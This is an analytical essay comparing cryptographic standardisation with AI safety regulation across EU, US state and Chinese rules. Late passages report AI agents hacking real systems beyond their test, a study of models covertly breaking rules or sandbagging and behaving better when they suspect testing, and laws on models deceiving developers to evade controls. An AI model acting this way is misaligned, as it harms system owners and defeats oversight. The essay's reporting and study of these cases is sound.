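Poor records can damage trust even when officials have done nothing wrong. In 2000 NIST added a set of elliptic curves to its standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who signed a file. A few numbers define each curve. To show that nobody had hand-picked them, the designers scrambled an arbitrary value, called a seed, with a published function and used the result to set one of the numbers.

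The NSA supplied the seeds for the NIST curves without explaining where they came from. A sceptic could suspect that the agency had tried millions of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, considers the suspicion reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The usual story about the seeds' origin was that an NSA mathematician had scrambled a joke sentence asking for a pay rise and then forgotten the wording.

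In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to find the real origin of the seeds. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), they came from timestamps. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote a separate program to confirm it.

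The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency left out the rest. But rejecting about half the candidates would have given it little chance to select seeds with a rare weakness, which would require rejecting far more.

A short note in the agency's files would have prevented the argument. A regulator that writes a particular test or threshold into an AI rule should publish how it chose the details and who proposed them, especially if the proposal came from a company the rule covers.

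### Replacing a standard before it fails

Even the successful encryption standards needed replacing. DES was obsolete by 1998, but NIST did not publish AES until 2001. The government had no successor ready because the NSA had resisted stronger standards.

The government is now replacing a much larger set of methods because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, which protect most internet connections. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so long-lasting secrets need protection before such a computer exists. NIST began another open competition in 2016, which led to the three post-quantum standards of 2024.

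The transition to quantum-resistant encryption is a prescriptive mandate with deadlines. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A 2026 executive order moved the deadline for the rest of the federal government from 2035 to 2030.

AI has made the change more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

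They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot check the findings as they checked the AES candidates, although British officials have confirmed that the discovery is real. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Industry responded very differently than it had to Clipper. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to adopt the new standards quickly. They could accept this advice partly because the replacement algorithms had come through a public contest.

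The replacements may not last either. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published quantum attacks on the mathematics of lattices, which underlies two of NIST's three new standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these attacks do not break the standards, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind them over the long run. NIST had prepared for this possibility by basing the third standard, for digital signatures, on different mathematics and by choosing a backup in 2025 for the lattice method that protects keys.

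Competition can also expose a weak design before anyone depends on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack in which Claude halved the effective key length of HAWK, a signature method that was still a candidate in a NIST contest. Cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide an attacker's work by about 18 billion billion. A second attack, on a deliberately weakened version of AES, was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, a loss of about eight to ten bits. Full AES was unaffected. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost at about $100,000 for each attack and the time for HAWK at 60 hours.

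If AI can find new attacks this cheaply, a standard may become unsafe much sooner than DES did. According to Otto, the NSA's advice treats the ability to replace an algorithm as at least as important as its strength. The agency told organisations to list where they use vulnerable algorithms and to decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. A mandate for an AI technique would likewise need an approved alternative, a record of which systems depend on the technique, and an official with the power to suspend it within days.

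### Why alignment has no equivalent of key strength

Choi hopes AI will be easier to standardise, partly because its core methods are mathematical. Developers can measure things such as how well a model predicts text or how often people prefer its answers. But none of these measures lets a regulator compare methods, set a minimum and recognise when a method no longer meets it, the way key strength does for encryption.

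Suppose two companies use different alignment techniques. In 1,000 tests, the first company's model obeys 2 harmful requests and the second company's obeys 5. A regulator could not conclude that the first technique was better, because a different set of requests might reverse the ranking, and the models may differ in many other ways. NIST can justify a minimum key length by calculating what an attacker would need to break the encryption, but the regulator could not do a similar calculation to justify a limit of 3 failures instead of 4.

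The two kinds of claim also differ in how easily other people can check them. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The speed-up against AES was harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem states the right thing. Nobody has yet written an agreed theorem for the claim that a model will never deceive its developers.

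An AI failure can be easy to verify. If a researcher publishes a prompt that makes a model reveal private data, other people can try it. But people usually abandon a cipher once someone finds a practical way to break it, whereas developers often keep a flawed model on the market and try to make the failure less frequent. A regulator then has to decide how many failures are acceptable and how serious they are, which cryptographers don't have to do for a broken cipher.

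NIST could still borrow the competition format. Teams could submit alignment techniques, apply them to the same model, and try to make one another's versions misbehave. This would give better evidence than each company testing its own work. But the result would not last as long as the choice of AES, because AES performs the same calculation on every computer, while an alignment technique that works on one model may fail on a more capable one.

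### AI practices that might qualify

A few practices around AI models resemble encryption much more than alignment does. The clearest example is protecting a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A government could require developers to encrypt stored weights with an approved algorithm, in a laboratory-validated product, and to keep the keys in tamper-resistant hardware. It could use existing tests, and everyone would agree that a stolen copy was a failure.

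The rule would have to stay that specific. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an employee with access or an intruder in the running system might still copy them. A broader duty to "keep weights secure" would cover these cases, but it would be as vague as NIST's voluntary frameworks.

Regulators could also require developers to record a digital fingerprint of the model they tested and of the model they released. The fingerprint would come from a hash function, another kind of algorithm that NIST has standardised, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the string. If the two fingerprints differed, the regulator could ask why. The reason might be innocent, since developers often compress a model before release. Matching fingerprints also would not rule out changes to the instructions or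 software around the model.

Fixed reporting formats are another good candidate for a mandate. Choi counts data formats and geographic codes among the standards that NIST handled well. A government could require every report of a serious AI incident to give the model's version, the date, the type of harm and the developer's response, in the same order and using the same categories. Software could reject incomplete reports, and officials could compare incidents across companies without rewriting each account.

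A correctly completed form may still contain a false statement, so the government would need some power to inspect the evidence behind it. A developer could also encrypt its weights, record its fingerprints and file every report on time, yet still release a dangerous model. These requirements would work best as part of a broader rule, much as the fixed test-coverage measure for aircraft software is used alongside more open objectives.

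## What AI laws and codes require today

No government has yet required AI developers to use a particular alignment method, as the US Department of Defense once required a particular programming language. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois mainly require frontier developers to plan for risks and disclose what they do, but let them choose their own safety techniques. China is more prescriptive, and its standard for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) sets how many questions companies put to a model and what score it needs to pass.

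| Requirement | Where | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the most serious risks and reduce them | EU | Management-based |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | EU | Management-based |
| Write a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | California, New York, Illinois | Management-based |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Management-based |
| Publish the framework and a report on each new model | California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure |
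| Report serious incidents to the government | EU, California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure |
| Send the government summaries of risks from using models inside the company | California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure |
| Test the model adversarially | EU | Prescriptive, but only about the type of test |
| Give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of test questions | China | Performance-based |
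| Build question banks of a set size and sample them in a set way | China | Prescriptive |
| Filter all training data | China | Prescriptive, with a choice of filters |

The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who report dangers, which does not fit any of the four kinds.

### The European Union's duties and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, conduct adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the models secure. It does not specify a training method or safeguard.

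The Commission published more detailed guidance in July 2025 as a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance how much risk they will accept, and sending the Commission a report on each model. They also agree to evaluate each systemic risk with methods such as benchmarks and human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. A provider that doesn't sign can show in another way that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

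The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists training a model to refuse certain requests only as one possible safeguard, along with filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages. It is more specific about protecting a model's weights, calling for stored weights to be encrypted with at least 256-bit security and the keys to be kept in a tamper-resistant chip. A company that uses another method must achieve the same objective. The Code therefore comes closest to prescribing a technique where cryptographers have already developed one that a laboratory can test.

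The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that existing models have an extra year, until 2027. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

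### California, New York and Illinois

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their safety frameworks must cover ten topics, including how they decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, secure its weights, and manage risks from using it internally. The law concentrates on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model helps kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

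A developer must also comply with its own framework, which can make a company's promise a binding technical requirement. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will check whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company skips the check, California can fine it, even though the law doesn't otherwise require one. The company may instead rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a fine gives companies good reason to keep their promises vague.

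California's legislators chose this approach over firmer mandates. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as a shift from direct control of companies' operations to transparency and reporting. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

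New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version legislators first passed for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban, and most of its duties match California's. New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident. It also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay for that office.

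Illinois requires the audit that California dropped. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require one every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the rest of the law as closely following the other two laws.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on its findings. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following the developer's own framework, and on the quality of the developer's internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe. The developer must publish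 a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

| Law | Dates | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
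| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their penalties are small for large developers, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Publicity and the threat of repeated lawsuits may matter more.

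These state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" and has called for federal law to override them. If these efforts ended the state laws, that would be no better evidence about the laws' merits than the withdrawal of a FIPS that duplicated an industry standard.

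### China's prescribed test

China's current standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because officials use it to support a mandatory filing process. Services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete this filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the 2024 document on which the standard is based, called for companies to submit a safety assessment when they filed.

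MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 services that had completed China's national filing by the end of 2025. The number had reached 988 by 30 June 2026, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a page by the consultancy AppInChina. The test therefore applies to hundreds of ordinary services, while the American laws cover a handful of frontier developers.

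The test also has a different purpose. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks that a model's answers should avoid, including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, several kinds of discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. Most of the 31 have little to do with the catastrophic risks in the American laws.

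The company builds three banks of questions and draws random samples from them:

| Question being tested | Smallest bank allowed | Smallest sample allowed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people, and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90 percent acceptable in each check |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
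| Does the model answer when it should? | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The 90 percent mark is in the standard's main requirements, while the two refusal marks come from an appendix of reference methods. The largest bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern national security, public order or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to divide the remaining 870. The company must update all three banks at least once a month. The questions that a model should answer have to cover topics such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding these subjects altogether.

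Suppose two companies test their chatbots with samples of the minimum size.

| Result | Needed to pass | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | At least 900 of 1,000 | 930 | 985 |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 945 | 990 |
| Questions correctly refused | At least 285 of 300 | 288 | 297 |
| Questions wrongly refused | At most 15 of 300 | 12 | 21 |

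Chatbot A passes, although the human checkers found 70 of its answers unacceptable. Chatbot B gave only 15 unacceptable answers but fails because it refused 21 questions that it should have answered, or 7 percent. For B to pass, its developer would have to make it less cautious. That would probably lead to a few more unacceptable answers, which the 90 percent mark easily allows. The mark also applies only to the total, so a chatbot could fail every question about one risk and still pass if it did well on the others.

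Each company writes its own questions, so companies' scores are not directly comparable. NIST, by contrast, tested every manufacturer's compiler with the same programs. The State Administration for Market Regulation also offers its methods to oversight departments and outside evaluators, who could use them to repeat a company's test or run their own.

The standard also covers model development. Before collecting data from any source, a company must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A person must review every item of data the company labels for safety training. When monitoring finds a problem, the company must improve the model through "targeted fine-tuning of instructions, reinforcement learning, and other methods". Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards the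 outputs developers want. This requirement is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring an alignment technique, but "other methods" lets companies choose a different one.

The Georgetown University researchers who published the English translation say it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete hard and release new models quickly.

### How "state of the art" clauses change without a new law

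Somebody has to revise numbers such as 2,000 questions and 90 percent as models change. Western rules avoid some of this work by referring to whatever good practice is at the time:

- Article 55 requires evaluation protocols "reflecting the state of the art".
- The European Code often expects "at least the state of the art", unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method.
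- California, New York and Illinois require a framework to explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".
- Illinois requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

Under the Chinese standard, when a cited document is dated, only that edition applies, and when it is undated, the latest edition applies. The federal FORTRAN standard worked like a dated citation, so it still required the 1978 version of the language twenty years later. A "state of the art" clause works like an undated citation, except that there is no single document to look up.

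Suppose that in 2027 developers usually ask a model a set of expert questions to test whether it can help with biological weapons. By 2029 better evidence has led them to use supervised trials with volunteers instead. A company that still relies only on the questions may then be breaking Article 55, even though nobody has amended it.

The company first decides what the clause means. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office can disagree, and the EU's Court of Justice can review any fine. The Code treats the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that companies already accept. One developer's new test could therefore raise what is expected of other developers.

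The American clauses are weaker. A California developer has to describe how it approaches industry practices, and a company that explained why it had adopted few of them might still comply. The attorney general could sue over a missing or misleading description, and a court would then decide what the law required. In Illinois, the auditor will be the first outsider to judge compliance. Auditors of frontier AI lack the long-established, accepted standards that financial auditors have, so the first few firms to do this work will strongly influence what counts as acceptable.

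These clauses reduce the delay that Choi criticised in the FIPS, but they make it harder for a company to know in advance whether it complies. They also let companies influence their own obligations. If every leading developer stopped running an expensive test, the test would no longer be part of the industry consensus, and a California regulator would have little basis to object. A European regulator could still argue that the test was the state of the art.

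Definitions need updating too. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, the Commission can change the EU's threshold for systemic risk through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this is inadequate and that a federal law should let agencies set binding standards based on industry's best practices. New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements, but the law does not expressly let it require a safety technique.

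### The late European standards

The EU planned to get much of the AI Act's technical detail from private standards bodies, as NIST had from ANSI. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's official journal, is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards were due by the end of April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline.

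The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement because companies would not have the standards in time. Under the proposal, the rules would start by December 2027 at the latest for the first group and by August 2028 for the second. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on those two dates in May 2026, which would give companies 16 more months for the first group and a year for the second.

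December 2027 is about four and a half years after the Commission's request, close to NIST's old estimate of five years for a standard written with an outside body. The original European timetable of two years was therefore optimistic. The EU avoided one of the Department of Defense's mistakes with Ada by moving its deadline when the supporting tools were late, but people affected by high-risk systems will have to wait longer for the Act's protection.

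The postponement does not apply to the duties of general-purpose model providers. These providers also have no harmonised standard to follow, but the Act lets them use the Code of Practice to show compliance until one exists. Experts were able to draft the Code in less than a year partly because it leaves many technical choices to the companies that sign it.

### Techniques that no law requires

None of the three state laws, the AI Act or the Chinese standard requires a developer to train its model on human preferences, train it to criticise its answers against written principles, monitor its written reasoning, or examine its internal workings for signs of deception. The voluntary European Code mentions transparency into a model's reasoning only as an example of an emerging safeguard. None of the laws names a published benchmark on which every frontier model must be tested.

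The state laws use the terms "fine-tuning" and "reinforcement learning" only in the definition of a frontier model, to specify which computing counts towards the threshold. An annex to the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe any "alignment and fine-tuning" in their technical documents. A regulator can therefore find out which techniques a company used, as Choi recommends, without prescribing them.

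All three states require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The laws do not specify how developers should look for such deception, so a company with poor monitoring could report fewer incidents than a careful competitor and appear to have the safer model.

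## Are alignment techniques settled enough to write into a rule?

The laws that leave out alignment techniques may be right, depending on whether the techniques stay current, whether experts agree on them, and whether they work. Much of the disagreement about the lessons of the software mandates is about the same questions.

### A rule drafted in January 2023

Suppose that a government had begun to write a rule for the most capable models in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A sensible drafter could have included these requirements:

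- Developers must train every model on human preferences.
- People must spend at least 500 hours trying to make each model misbehave before its release.
- Any model that scores above 80 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, must go through extra safety tests.

If the rule had taken as long as a federal computing standard, three to five years, it would have come into force between January 2026 and January 2028.

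The exam threshold would have gone out of date first. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, scored 70 percent on the MMLU exam, so an 80 percent threshold would have covered only models stronger than those the public had seen. GPT-4 scored 86 percent when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By 2026 every frontier model would exceed the threshold, along with many small models that nobody considers dangerous.

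Choosing a much harder exam would not have helped for long. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems with answers that software can check, did not exist in January 2023. Around the start of 2025, the best score rose from 2 percent to 24 percent when OpenAI announced its o3 model. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI who was more optimistic about its progress than most forecasters, had predicted in 2025 that models would reach 32 percent by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

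| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task, in human working time, that models finish 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
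| Solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

Errors of this size would cause problems for a legal threshold. Suppose a regulator in 2025 had set extra duties for any model scoring above 50 percent on FrontierMath. Todd also forecast 97 percent for 2030, and a straight line between the two forecasts crosses 50 percent in late 2027 or early 2028. Models actually crossed it between the end of 2025 and September 2026, which would have left the regulator at least a year less than expected to prepare the tests.

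Forecasts over a shorter period did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecaster expected models to score 40 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points. A regulator that reset its thresholds every year might therefore keep roughly in step with the models, but NIST's timetable would be too slow.

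A model's score also depends on how the tester runs the benchmark. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability. A rule that named a benchmark would also have to set that limit, and keep revising it as computing became cheaper.

The requirement for human testers would have become outdated less obviously. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for testing its classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It wanted an internal method that could find ways around them at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October with an automated system, almost three months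 early.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) describes how Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human submissions to eight bounty challenges, each on three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

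A company with such a system would gain nothing under the 2023 rule and would still have to pay for 500 hours of a slower, weaker method. But the result covers one kind of filter and one subject, and Anthropic measured its system against the human submissions. If developers stopped paying people to attack their models, they would lose that check on their automated attackers.

Training on human preferences is harder to judge. Developers still use it, so most could comply in 2026 with little effort. But under a strict version of the rule, Anthropic would have needed a waiver before the first day. In December 2022 it had published a method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles, and a model's judgements replace people's in training it to avoid harm.

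The bigger problem is that models now do different work. Todd counts reinforcement learning and software that lets models act as agents among the four main drivers of recent progress. A person can compare two answers to a medical question, but few people could follow an agent through several hundred steps on a computer network and notice the step where it used a password it should not have had.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its AI agents broke into real computer systems. The company had switched off their safeguards against hacking for a test, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A developer could train a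 model on human preferences exactly as the 2023 rule required and still release one with both faults.

### Practices that have lasted

A defender of mandates could reply that the imaginary drafter chose the wrong level of detail. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) describes practices for frontier developers, including evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, protecting their weights and checking their training data. Each appears in at least one law or code now in force.

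Testing before release is the best example. In late 2024 AISI published results from its pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and it was still testing unreleased models in late 2026. In 2025 three leading developers added safeguards to new models because their own pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

The tests changed a great deal over the same period. In 2024, AISI said that a common way to assess a model's abilities was to ask it hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. By 2026, it was testing whether models could carry out multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks and whether they would sabotage AI safety research. The older tests had become too easy. AISI found that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time in 2025, up from less than 5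 percent in late 2023.

| Practice that lasted | An earlier version | A version from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Hundreds of questions with automatic scoring | Attacks on simulated networks that take many steps |
| Attack the model's safeguards | Rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | An automated system, checked against the outsiders' results |
| Describe how the model should behave | General principles used in training | A published specification of the model's intended behaviour |

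A law that required only what the first column lists would probably have needed no amendment since 2023, partly because it would have demanded so little. A company that asked its model ten easy questions the night before release could say it had tested the model. NIST's testing guidelines had the same defect. A requirement needs detail to be enforceable, and that detail goes out of date.

One compromise is to put the lasting practice in the law and the current version in an annex that officials revise, but they would have to revise it quickly. The international network of AI institutes that governments set up in 2024 completed its first best-practice document, on evaluation, in July 2026 (AISI, 2026). AI models' scores on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2 percent to over 90 percent in less time.

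Companies revise their own rules much faster. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its safety policy that took effect between late April and early July 2026. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for two of the most serious risks, AI that automates AI research and AI that helps develop novel biological or chemical weapons. A company may revise its rules often because it is learning or because it found the old version inconvenient, and the number of versions does not show which.

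California's law should produce better evidence, because developers' published frameworks will show which methods they keep. In 2029 a researcher could list the specific methods in the January 2026 frameworks and count how many each company still used, how many it had replaced with something better and how many it had dropped. If companies still used most of them, Choi's argument about slow standards would be much weaker for AI. If the frameworks had kept only their general headings, a government would have good reason to leave specific methods out of its statutes.

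### What experts agree on

Experts readily agree on general practices. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and several colleagues asked 92 specialists from companies, universities and civil society about 50 statements on what leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who answered, 98 percent agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit their models, restrict how people use those models and attack them to find weaknesses.

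One survey statement was that companies should implement state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques, but it didn't name any. Safety specialists are unlikely to object to that. The survey is good evidence that a government could require testing and audits without much expert opposition, but it cannot show which alignment technique the 51 respondents would have chosen, or whether they would have agreed on one.

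Companies' own policies agree at about the same level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies that had published a safety policy. The policies METR first studied, in 2024, all call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help with a biological weapon. But the companies did not arrive at this independently. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Eight of the 20 had not published by the end of 2025. Australia's Department of Industry says in *Second key update* that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders struggle to verify the commitments.

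Companies agree on broader principles even more easily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed ten principles for responsible development in December 2026, after two months of negotiation that began with an invitation from King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Competitors can promise a "human-centred approach" even if they disagree on nearly every technical question.

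The largest scientific review of the field, the second International AI Safety Report, does not endorse techniques. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* (2026) notes that the report, published in February 2026, makes no specific policy recommendations. This was a deliberate choice about its role, not a sign that the experts disagreed. A November 2025 update to the first report is more informative. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said developers had better ways to train and monitor models, but that it was "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms".

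In the 2025 Singapore Consensus, AI scientists from several countries agreed on research priorities for building trustworthy AI systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. This shared list of problems helps a government decide what research to fund, but it gives little support to a rule that treats one of the problems as solved.

There is also little agreement on newer practices. Several developers now publish a model specification, a document that describes how they intend their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing one and listed eight open problems. A government could use a disclosure rule to require developers to publish these documents long before anyone agreed on what a good one contains.

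AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". After three years of testing frontier models, its staff should know as well as anyone in government whether a technique is ready for a rule. Still, AISI is part of a government department, and ministers may have decided against mandates for economic or diplomatic reasons rather than technical ones. Choi's reading of NIST's silence has the same weakness.

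A better survey would ask specialists to accept or reject actual rule text, such as "Developers must remove the following categories of biological data before training", and ask those who reject it to write their own version. If most of the replacements were similar, the disagreement would be over drafting, and officials could settle it. If the replacements varied widely, or most people said that no technique should be compulsory, the field would not be ready for a rule. The sample would need enough people who are not paid by AI companies, and researchers could use the companies' technical documents to check whether their practice matched their employees' answers.

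### Whether the techniques work

Alignment researchers can make the kind of fair comparison the Department of Defense never had for Ada. They can copy a model, train one copy with a technique, leave the other unchanged, and give both the same tests.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied whether deliberative alignment could reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall written principles and reason about them before it acts. The researchers used principles against acting covertly or deceiving people, then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, a smaller model.

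A thirtyfold reduction is strong evidence that the technique does something useful. But a model that acted covertly in 0.4 percent of a million such situations would still do so 4,000 times. The cause of the reduction is also uncertain. The trained models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them, and the researchers showed that models behave better when they believe this, so some of the improvement could disappear in ordinary use.

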